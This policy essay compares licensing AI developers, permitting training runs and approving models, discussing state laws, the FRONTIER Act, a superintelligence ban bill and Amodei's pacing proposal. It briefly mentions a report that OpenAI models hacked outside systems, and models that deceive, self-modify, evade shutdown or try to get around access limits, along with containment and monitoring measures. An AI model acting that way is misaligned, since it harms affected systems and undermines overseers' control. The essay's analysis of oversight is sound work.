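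The best-known US proposal for a developer license dates from 2023. That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to revoke the license. In September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a short framework for legislation that would have required a license for companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.

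An independent oversight body would have run the scheme, with power to audit applicants. To hold a license, a company would have had to register information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The framework uses "register" and "license" almost interchangeably, but its conditions apply to a company's continuing programs, so it licenses the company rather than individual models. The senators did not specify how long a license would last or what would happen to models already in use, and Congress never enacted the framework.

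### Would a license protect the incumbents?

Altman's testimony made many people suspicious of licensing, because OpenAI was then the leading company and a license would burden its challengers. This suspicion has a long history. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) traces modern registers of authorized trades partly to medieval guilds, whose charters gave members exclusive rights and controlled entry.

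Licensing can protect incumbents in several ways. Applying costs large and small companies about the same, so it is a greater burden for small ones. Officials tend to learn good practice from the companies they already supervise, and may then expect every applicant to work the same way. If the authority is slow to decide, companies that already have a license can keep training models while new applicants wait.

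The usual reply is to set the threshold high. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI can afford lawyers and a safety department, and a startup that spends $20 million would not need a license. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a high threshold reduces the pressure toward market concentration that would come from regulating smaller companies. The cost of computing also keeps far more companies out of frontier development than having to apply for a license would.

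This reply deals with the cost better than with the delay. A startup is exempt while it is small, but it must ask for permission just as it becomes able to compete with the leaders. A model can be out of date in six months, so a slow decision could do as much damage as a refusal. Published criteria and a firm deadline would help, as would letting an applicant continue its existing work during the review. The authority could also accept any security system that meets a stated standard, so that newcomers need not copy the incumbents' methods. With safeguards like these, the incumbency objection is mostly about how the license is designed. It would remain serious if the authority had wide discretion and no deadline.

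### State laws and a White House pledge without a license

US state AI laws impose duties on developers but do not require them to obtain permission. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. All three apply their heavier duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, uses the same computing threshold but different financial thresholds.

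| | What a large developer must file to operate | Fine for not filing | Required outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nothing | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | $1,000 a day | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure statement, renewed every year | $1,000 a day | Annual audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Disclosure statement, renewed every year | $10,000 a day | Annual audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers |

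Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. No official has to approve the framework before the developer trains or releases a model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues on how to implement the law, explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safety practices and gives government bodies ways to check their claims.

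Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act requires frameworks and model reports identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but it adds a registration rule that superficially resembles a license. The statute, published as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), forbids large frontier developers to "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The company must also pay a share of the supervising office's costs.

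New York put the new office inside its Department of Financial Services, which licenses banks and insurers, but did not give it the same power over AI developers. The registration section does not let officials refuse a company they consider unsafe or cancel its registration for poor safety. A company that has filed and paid can go ahead even if the office never replies, so the rule requires notification rather than approval. A company that failed to file for a full year would be fined $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue that brings a company under the rule.

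Hadfield proposes a national register of frontier models. Developers would have to tell the government confidentially about each model's training, tests and known risks, but the register would set no safety standards. Commercial buyers would have to verify that a model was registered, so the government could quickly halt its use by suspending the entry. If a similar register listed companies instead of models, suspending a company's entry would work like suspending a developer license, even though the company had passed no test to register.

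Illinois requires a disclosure statement like New York's. It is also the only one of the three states to require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor examines whether the company has met the framework requirements and how well its internal controls work. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted report. Each company defines its own risk thresholds, so an auditor could find that a company had followed a lax plan. A bad audit would not by itself stop the company's work, although the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the framework and $3 million for later ones.

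The Illinois bill passed the House by 110 votes to none, and AI companies supported it, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). Its duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and it gives no official the power to keep a newcomer out. Industry support can be a sign that a law protects incumbents, but these companies may just have found this one easy to comply with.

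The White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets out similar controls as a voluntary pledge. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino describes four layers: the company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives reports from all of them.

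A developer license might demand organizational controls like these. But the accord creates no legal duty, and a company that abandoned its board committee would not lose any permission. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reported that Trump called the pact "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Basu also noted a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, internal warnings are not enough when the people who receive them can ignore them.

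*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators working on a draft in September wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Neither measure would itself require developers to get a license.

### What the FRONTIER Act would authorize

The FRONTIER Act would license inspectors but not developers. Six members of the House from both parties introduced it on July 23, 2026, and in September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page still showed it in committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. As in New York, the company would file and pay without needing anyone's approval. The Commerce Department official in charge would publish a list of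 the companies that had filed, but would have no power to refuse a statement because a company is unsafe. If a company didn't file, the Attorney General could seek an injunction as well as the daily fine.

A developer would count as "large" if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years. The revenue requirement would let a well-funded laboratory with no product avoid the registration and audit duties. "Very large" developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organization. Any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report serious incidents and publish information about new models. The department could raise these thresholds by regulation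 but could not lower them, so Congress would have to change the law if better methods allowed a smaller training run to produce an equally dangerous model.

The license would go to the verification organizations. An applicant would submit its methods and its staff's qualifications, and the department could license it only after finding it independent of the AI industry and its plan adequate. The department would have to revoke the license if the organization lost its independence, seriously departed from its plan or failed to notice that a model it had assessed was unacceptably risky. This is full pre-approval of an organization, since an unlicensed verifier could not do the work.

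The verifier would get access to a developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. Like an Illinois auditor, it would check whether the developer had followed its own plan, but it would also judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The developer would have 14 days to respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on the response. An unfavorable opinion would go to the department but would not itself stop any training or release.

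Only an emergency order would do that. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A verifier that discovered such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could issue the first order on a preliminary finding, and it would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. By default, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

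This is a power to block, and an order would apply only to what a company does with particular models. The bill would also make this procedure the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to it.

The bill would also limit the states. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the bill's preemption clause targets. The clause mentions state catastrophic-risk rules that require a developer to obtain certification, registration "or other approval" as a condition of developing or releasing a model. If Congress passed the bill, states probably could not license developers for that purpose, and no federal license would replace a state one.

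### A good company with a bad project

Licensing can also fail when the company is qualified. An official who examines a developer in January may find excellent security and a competent safety team, but cannot know about an unusually risky training run that the company will plan in June. The company would not need new permission for that run, because the main attraction of a license is that it spares the developer repeated applications.

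Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models and, between those reports, any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm. This would help because the law would not have to define a "new model". The developer would have to report whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new way of combining old ones. The weakness is that the company makes the first judgment about what is major and can proceed without waiting for the authority to respond. An authority could also require separate consent for certain projects, as the select agent rules do for restricted experiments, which would make the scheme part license and part permit.

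Bank supervisors deal with a similar problem. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks in the United States, keeps resident examiners at the largest ones, where they can see how a new line of business develops without waiting for an application or an annual inspection. The examiners can by law examine all of a bank's affairs, and the agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice without revoking its charter.

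Evaluators could work inside an AI developer in the same way, with access close to an employee's, and learn about the June training run while the company was still planning it. Of the laws and bills above, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring this. Its licensed verifiers would monitor the largest developers continuously. If a verifier found that an earlier favorable assessment was no longer valid, it would have to tell the department within seven days. The department could also demand an extra assessment at any time, such as after a serious incident.

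The bill would guarantee verifiers access, but a developer could impose reasonable security and confidentiality rules on its verifier. The verifier would have to describe any important restriction in its report. The public version could leave out trade secrets and security details, so outsiders could not check everything the verifier had relied on. The department could ask for the full text.

The verifiers would also lack a bank supervisor's authority. They could recommend changes but could not order anyone to pause a training run, and each developer would choose its own verifier. Evaluators whom a company admitted voluntarily would be in an even weaker position, because the company could set the terms of their access and end it.

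Regulators do not always use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review the following month concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they had found. A developer license could require a company to give examiners access, and the licensing authority could withdraw the license if the company ignored them. The authority would also need milder powers, such as ordering a pause to one project, because officials would hesitate to close a whole company over a single training run.

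## Permitting the training run

A training permit authorizes one training run or project that a developer has described in advance. If the law required one, a licensed company that planned an unusually risky run in June would have to apply before starting it, even if it had done well in its January inspection. The application would cover the amount of computing, the data, the site, who can access the weights, and the tests the company will run during training. If the authority revoked the permit, the company would have to stop that run but could continue its other projects and keep selling its existing models. University biosafety committees already work this way when they review an experiment's protocol.

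### Why decide before training starts

The case for permits has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model can do harm before its developer releases it.
2. Once a model's weights exist, someone can steal them, and nobody can recall the copies.
3. A very large run takes a lot of planning and equipment, so an authority can learn about it in advance.
4. The last safe moment to refuse is therefore before the run starts.

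The testing incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 are evidence for the first premise. Developers give new models tools and realistic tasks well before customers see them.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a scale of five security levels from the research organization RAND. A company at the third level could probably prevent theft by criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but no AI company had reached that level when Belfield wrote. Defending against a foreign state would take the fourth or fifth level.

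Belfield also gives the best evidence that authorities could detect large runs in advance. Only a few companies can train at the frontier, they do so once or twice a year, and each run occupies much of a company's computing power for months. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If spending kept growing at the same rate, a run in 2030 could take ten thousand times as many. It would use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, roughly the demand of a city of a million people, so a company could hardly build the facilities for it in secret.

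This premise depends on size, though. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if developers could spread a run across many sites or use better algorithms to get the same results with less computing. OpenAI released o1-mini, an early sign of such algorithms, in September 2024, the month the paper is dated.

The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. When a run starts, the weights are random numbers, worthless to a thief. They become valuable, and perhaps dangerous, as training continues, so stopping a run a tenth of the way through might be just as safe as refusing it at the outset. Deciding at the start is more practical, though, because everyone can identify that point and the company has not yet spent the money. An official who considers canceling a half-finished run will be under great pressure not to, because canceling it would destroy an investment that may be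 worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The premises also do not favor permits over licenses in every respect. An annual security inspection under a license could protect the weights of every model a company trains that year. A permit is more useful when a run differs from the company's usual work, for instance because it is far larger, takes place in a new data center or trains the model in a sensitive subject such as virology.

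### From notice to permission

Belfield, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, expected permits to develop from weaker rules. At first, companies would only have to notify the government of a planned frontier training run.

Next, the company would have to submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the run is acceptably safe. Regulators require similar documents from companies that build and operate nuclear power plants. Independent assessors might comment on the company's case, or outside auditors might assess the risk themselves. But unless the law let somebody reject a weak safety case, the company could file one and start training anyway, so the requirement would only be a form of notification.

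In the last stage, regulators would approve particular runs in advance, as they do for some high-risk biological experiments and for rocket launches. The developer would have to convince them that a run's risks were low enough before starting it.

Belfield would enforce all this through the supply of advanced chips. A company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough of them for a frontier run. Auditors of the largest data centers would receive anonymized reports of how heavily the chips were used. They might also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported run, and the auditor could detect this without seeing what the chip was computing. The authority could halt an unreported run and penalize both the developer and the data center.

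Belfield's scheme also has an element of licensing, because access to chips depends on a company's overall compliance. Release requires a separate decision, so a developer with a training permit would not automatically be free to sell the resulting model.

Belfield argues that the burden would be small, since companies already assess risks when they plan an expensive run and would only need to share the results. This is plausible for the paperwork, but waiting for a decision could be a larger burden, particularly for a company whose rival already has a permit.

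### A safety case for a model that does not exist

The simplest safety argument for a finished model is that testers tried hard to make it do something dangerous and failed. A developer cannot make that argument before training. According to Belfield, a safety case at that stage would probably contain evidence about the model's expected capabilities and risks, details of information security, and plans for evaluation.

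Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, five times as many as its last one. The developer could estimate the new model's abilities by training several much smaller models by the same method, testing them on tasks related to hacking and biological weapons, and extrapolating. Its last full-size model would provide another point of comparison. In its application, the developer should give a range rather than a single prediction, and say what it will do if the model's abilities fall at the upper end.

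The section on security would explain where the company stores the weights, who can copy them and how hired attackers fared when they tried to steal a dummy file. A section on containment would show that the model cannot reach the internet or the company's own systems, since during some kinds of training a model runs programs and uses other software. Finally, the company would list the tests it plans to run during training, the results that would make it stop the run, and who has the authority to stop it. That person's bonus should not depend on the launch date.

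Before a training run starts, an inspector can check the locks and network connections, but can't confirm that the developer's forecast of the model's capabilities is right or that the developer will follow its testing schedule. A cautious authority might therefore ask for precautions that would be adequate even if the forecast were badly wrong, such as protecting the weights from the start as if the model could help design a weapon. That would make the safety case more reliable but the run more expensive.

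Nuclear regulators judge a reactor's safety before anyone builds it and again before it operates. This is a useful precedent for permitting training runs, but a limited one, because engineers can predict how a reactor will behave far better than anyone can predict what a model will learn.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that comes closest to requiring permission to train is H.R. 10538, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a system of approvals.

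The ban that Sanders and Casar summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would cover building or deploying artificial superintelligence. The term includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

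The pause would cover "advanced" AI, which the section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws and, by Belfield's estimate, half of what was used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Because it would have no end date, a Congress that disliked the department could prolong the pause by refusing to fund it.

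#### Does the permission go to a lab, a project or a system?

Stan reports that once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department before it could build or sell advanced AI. The main permission would therefore go to the lab. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, an article by Wilkins (2026), likewise describes the department giving AI labs credentials to work on advanced AI. A company without a charter could not train such a model, as the headline suggests, but one charter could cover many training runs.

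A second permission applies to the system. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the department's rules would have to require companies to get final approval before public deployment. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also describes federal approval before deployment.

The bill controls training projects less than it controls developers or models. According to Roll Call, the department's rules would require companies to submit plans before development, but the approval that the article describes comes later, at deployment. The department would be issuing training permits if companies needed its consent to each plan before training, but if it only collected the plans, a chartered company could file one and begin. So the bill is best classified as a developer license combined with model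 approval, which the department might extend to individual projects.

#### Access and punishment

Wilkins says labs would have to give the head of the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers. The department could also change the definition of "advanced" as the technology developed. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Sanders and Casar would have the new agency monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise both the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of abilities such as evading shutdown.

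Individuals who violated the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business. Wilkins adds that employees could be barred from the industry for ten years.

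Such severe penalties are hard to combine with a ban on an outcome, because a developer may not know whether a run will produce a system that exceeds human performance until the run is finished or nearly finished. The federal policy on gain-of-function research has the same difficulty, since it also bans research by its result. Developers who risked prison would want the department to tell them in advance whether a planned run was lawful, which might lead the department to issue permits even if the bill did not require them.

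The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify a system's own functions. It says the bill would ban systems that display them, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. The difference matters because a ban on systems that can deceive people, taken literally, might cover most chatbots now on sale, which can write a convincing lie on request.

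In September, Cappelletti judged that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won a majority in the November elections, but Wilkins wrote that it was unclear whether the party's moderates would support the bill. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Some opponents object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such agreements a goal of US policy, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

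### Amodei's proposal to block and to wait

In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a different way to control training. Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but thinks companies must slow down enough to handle the next stage safely. The essay outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier.

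Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The assessment would cover the model's alignment and the company's monitoring and security. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would also test frontier models. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that presented an "unacceptable risk to the public". To prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, it would have to follow a defined administrative procedure.

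This is a power to block rather than a permit, because a run would be lawful if the company assessed the risks and the government never responded. Officials would have to notice a dangerous run and justify stopping it, whereas a permit applicant has to convince the authority that a run is safe enough. If there were too few officials, more runs would go ahead without a serious review. The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside every frontier company would help, because they could warn the government while a run was still being planned.

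Amodei's proposal would set a lower standard for intervening than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. It would also leave states free to go further in most areas, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A state might then be able to require training permits, which the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause appears designed to prevent.

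#### Capability thresholds or limits on computing

Amodei would have the government block models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and would rather limit how much computing companies use for AI research and development.

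A capability threshold targets the danger more directly than a cap on computing, but someone has to measure the capability and judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Lifland thinks disputes over those judgments are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but still wants the government to have the power to block, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. A cap on computing would be easier to check, but it would restrict harmless research along with dangerous research.

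#### The waiting period

The proposed speed limit would apply to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially.

The wait would end without anyone's approval. If the agency did nothing, the company could then use the model to develop its successor. The rule would begin to resemble a permit only if the agency could keep extending the wait. Because the rule would regulate the use of a model that already exists, it would do nothing about theft during training.

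Lifland's estimates suggest that a wait on every improvement could slow AI development more than a delay at the start of a training run. In the median estimate, a 60-to-90-day wait on every improvement from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Delaying a pretraining run (the first and usually largest stage of training) by six weeks, while other research continued, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland considers the two-to-three-day figure slightly too low, and all of these estimates are highly uncertain.

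The likely reason is that researchers can keep improving their methods while a big run waits, but they lose the help of their best model during a waiting period. If this is right, slow permitting would do little to hold back the technology, and the case for a permit scheme would depend on the runs it refused or made safer.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement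 takes off, in which case the waits would total just 12 weeks.

### What counts as one run

A permit rule has to specify where one training run ends and another begins, and which computing counts toward a run's size. Amodei's proposed risk assessments raise a similar question, because a company would have to provide one for each "new frontier model".

During a long training run, chips fail and training sometimes becomes unstable. Engineers then return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and continue from there. Requiring a new permit for each restart would be pointless, but engineers can also use a restart to change the plan, for instance by adding a large collection of virology papers to the data. A sensible rule would let the developer resume the approved run without a new permit but require an amendment for any material change, as biosafety committees do when researchers change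 an approved experiment.

Synthetic data is training material that another model has written. Producing it can take a great deal of computing, none of which changes the new model's weights. If the rule ignored this computing, a developer could do less training and use more computing to prepare excellent data. If the rule counted it, officials would have to decide how to treat data that the developer used for several models or bought from another company.

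After pretraining, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Generating the attempts can take much more computation than adjusting the weights. A rule that counted only the adjustments could therefore miss most of the computation, even though the adjustments depend on the attempts.

Continual training has no natural end. If a developer updates a model every week, each update may be tiny, but the model could be very different after two years, so someone has to decide when the original permission runs out.

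A hypothetical project shows how much the counting rule matters when a law requires a permit for more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the pretraining that leads to the final model, and another 1 × 10²⁵ on a stretch of pretraining that it discards after a fault. An older model uses 2 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data. Reinforcement learning takes 2.5 × 10²⁵, and an update six months after release takes 1.5 × 10²⁵.

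| What the law counts | Total operations | Permit needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Successful pretraining only | 7 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Successful pretraining and reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Successful pretraining, reinforcement learning and the discarded stretch | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Successful pretraining, reinforcement learning and the later update | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes, but only for the update |
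| Successful pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data | 1.15 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Everything | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Counting the discarded stretch of training is hard to justify on grounds of risk, because it did not affect the final model. Another developer with more reliable chips could produce an identical model without needing a permit. But counting everything is the easiest rule to enforce, because usage reports like those Belfield proposes can show that chips were busy, whereas establishing what they were doing takes closer inspection.

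If the law counts later updates toward the threshold, the model crosses it a third of the way through an update, when customers have been using the model for six months. The authority would then decide whether to permit a modest change to a model whose original training it never reviewed. California's SB 53 counts the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but it uses the total to decide which companies have duties and does not require permits.

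A law that did not count later training toward the total would be easy to evade. A developer could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, declare the run finished and start a "new" one from the same weights. Counting all the computing used to train a model and the models it was built from would prevent this, but then even brief fine-tuning of a very large model would need a permit. SB 1047 dealt with a similar problem by setting a separate minimum for fine-tuning.

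The authority could avoid some of these disputes by permitting a project with a fixed computing budget and an end date. In the example, the developer might apply for up to 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations over 18 months, including those used for synthetic data, failed attempts and updates. It could then restart or update the model freely within those limits, but would have to return to the authority before exceeding them or making a material change. The threshold would still determine who has to apply, so developers should have to estimate the whole project's computing before they begin and promptly report any increase.

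### Deciding before anyone knows what the model can do

The main objection to permits is that people often learn about a model's capabilities only after training or, as Belfield acknowledges, even after deployment. A large run might produce nothing dangerous, while a smaller one with a better method might produce something nobody foresaw. An authority that cannot tell in advance which runs are dangerous will approve some of them and refuse some safe ones.

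Supporters of permits can reply that training is partly predictable. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A developer can use such forecasts to check whether a run is going to plan, but an official can't use them to determine whether the model will be able to break into a power company's network. Specific abilities are harder to predict than average performance. Forecasts based on earlier models are also least reliable when the developer is trying a new method, which is when an advance review would be most valuable.

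The authority could also permit the run in stages. For the developer that wants to use 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the first permit might cover only 10²⁶, not much more than the 8 × 10²⁵ used for its last model. The developer would then test a checkpoint and apply to continue to 2 × 10²⁶, then test again and apply for the full amount. Officials would have evidence about the model itself when they made the second and third decisions, and the first stage would be unlikely to go far beyond what the developer already knew how to handle.

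Staged permits have technical problems. A half-trained model has usually not had the reinforcement learning that makes it good at following instructions and using tools, so ordinary tests would understate what the finished model could do. Testers would need to copy the checkpoint and give the copy some of that later training before testing it, and tens of thousands of chips might sit idle in the meantime. The authority could let training continue during the tests, up to a set limit, but the model might then acquire a dangerous ability before the results arrived. More frequent checkpoints would reduce that risk but increase the cost.

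A single permit with stopping conditions would be cheaper than staged permits, which would stop the run at each checkpoint until the authority agreed to the next stage. Under a single permit, the developer might have to halt the run and lock down the weights if a checkpoint gave useful help with a biological weapon or tried to get around the limits on its access. Otherwise, the run could continue without further approval.

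Stopping conditions work only if somebody looks for the warning signs. As Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out about capability thresholds, a company has a reason to avoid finding an ability that would bring restrictions. A developer that has already spent most of its budget will also be tempted to explain away a bad result. The permit should therefore specify the tests in advance and let outside evaluators run them on the checkpoints and report directly to the authority.

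Officials could refuse a permit without a forecast if the developer keeps its weights on poorly protected servers, will not admit outside testers or broke the conditions of its last permit. A developer license could cover much of this, so the extra benefit of a training permit depends largely on the later stages of the run, when officials can examine a partly trained model. It also depends on whether officials would be willing to halt an expensive run because of a test result that the developer disputes.

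## Approving the model

A model approval authorizes the release or use of one trained model. Because it comes after training, the application can describe what the model can do, how it behaved in tests, which safeguards will be in place and who will have access. Most proposals for model approval control public release, and few cover a developer's own use of a model before release.

The best argument for model approval is that nobody can test a model until it exists. An official who licenses a developer judges its staff and security, and one who permits a training run relies largely on forecasts. After training, testers can check whether the model can break into a simulated power company, measure how much it helps a novice with laboratory work and try to get past its safeguards. These tests give the official evidence about the model that people will use.

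Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval scheme for frontier AI, describes a drug disaster that shows the value of such evidence. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a widely used drug. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavor, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a deadly antifreeze ingredient, and killed more than 100 people before the government could retrieve it all. A toxicity test of the product would have revealed the danger, which an inspector could easily have missed when visiting the company or reading its plan to dissolve a familiar drug.

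Approving a model comes too late to prevent a theft or an accident during training, a disadvantage that training permits are meant to avoid.

### When approval works, and where frontier AI fits badly

Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examined the idea of an FDA for AI in a 2024 paper with Carson Ezell. They define approval regulation as "experimental minima" (the least testing a company must do on a product) combined with a government license that depends at least partly on that testing. A rule that requires tests but lets the company release the product regardless of the results has only the first component.

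Carpenter and Ezell conclude that approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly if a government applied it simplistically. They identify four areas of weak fit: the regulated product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, the risks may spread, and many actors share the work of building and using AI. These problems suggest that approval works best when the product stays the same after approval, experiments can reveal its likely harms, the harms fall mainly on its users, and one company controls what reaches them. Most drugs nearly meet all four conditions.

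A chatbot is harder to define as a product than a pill, which has a fixed composition and dose. It consists of weights, instructions, safety filters and connections to other software, and its developer may change any of them in a given week. The same weights can also be safe behind a monitored website but dangerous as a download, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. An approval that covered only the weights would therefore omit much of what determines the risk, but one that covered every component would need renewal each time the developer changed something.

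The second problem is what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can assign meaningful odds to the outcomes. Drug trials mostly deal with risks that researchers can estimate. If the true rate of a side effect is *p*, the chance that *n* patients all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. A trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure is therefore good evidence that fewer than one in 1,000 future patients will, if they resemble those in the trial.

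The same formula is much less reassuring for a model. If a model gives no dangerous help in 10,000 test conversations, its failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, but a service with 100 million conversations a day could still produce almost 30,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, which they won't if attackers are searching for the rare prompts that work. Testers also can't use any sample of conversations to estimate the odds of a kind of harm they did not think to look for.

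The FDA can accept a drug with a serious side effect because the patients who bear the risk are usually the ones who may benefit. That reasoning fails when an AI model's harms can spread beyond its users. If a model helps one user in ten million to release a contagious pathogen, almost everyone harmed will be someone other than that user. Averaging benefits and risks over users would hide this harm, so an AI regulator would have to judge the worst plausible use.

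Finally, a drug company controls its formula and its factories. With AI, one company may train the model, a second may run it on its servers, and a third may build it into a product, which a customer then connects to an email account. The developer that applies for approval can make only limited promises about what the others will do.

These difficulties don't rule out model approval. Carpenter and Ezell expect better testing methods and lessons from other AI regulation to help overcome some of them. Their analysis suggests that governments should experiment with the rules before making them permanent.

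### The steps in *Certified Safe*

Salvador is more optimistic, and takes the scheme from aviation. Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design. The equivalent process for a frontier model has five steps:

1. A company that plans to use more than a large, fixed amount of computing to train a model enters the certification process.
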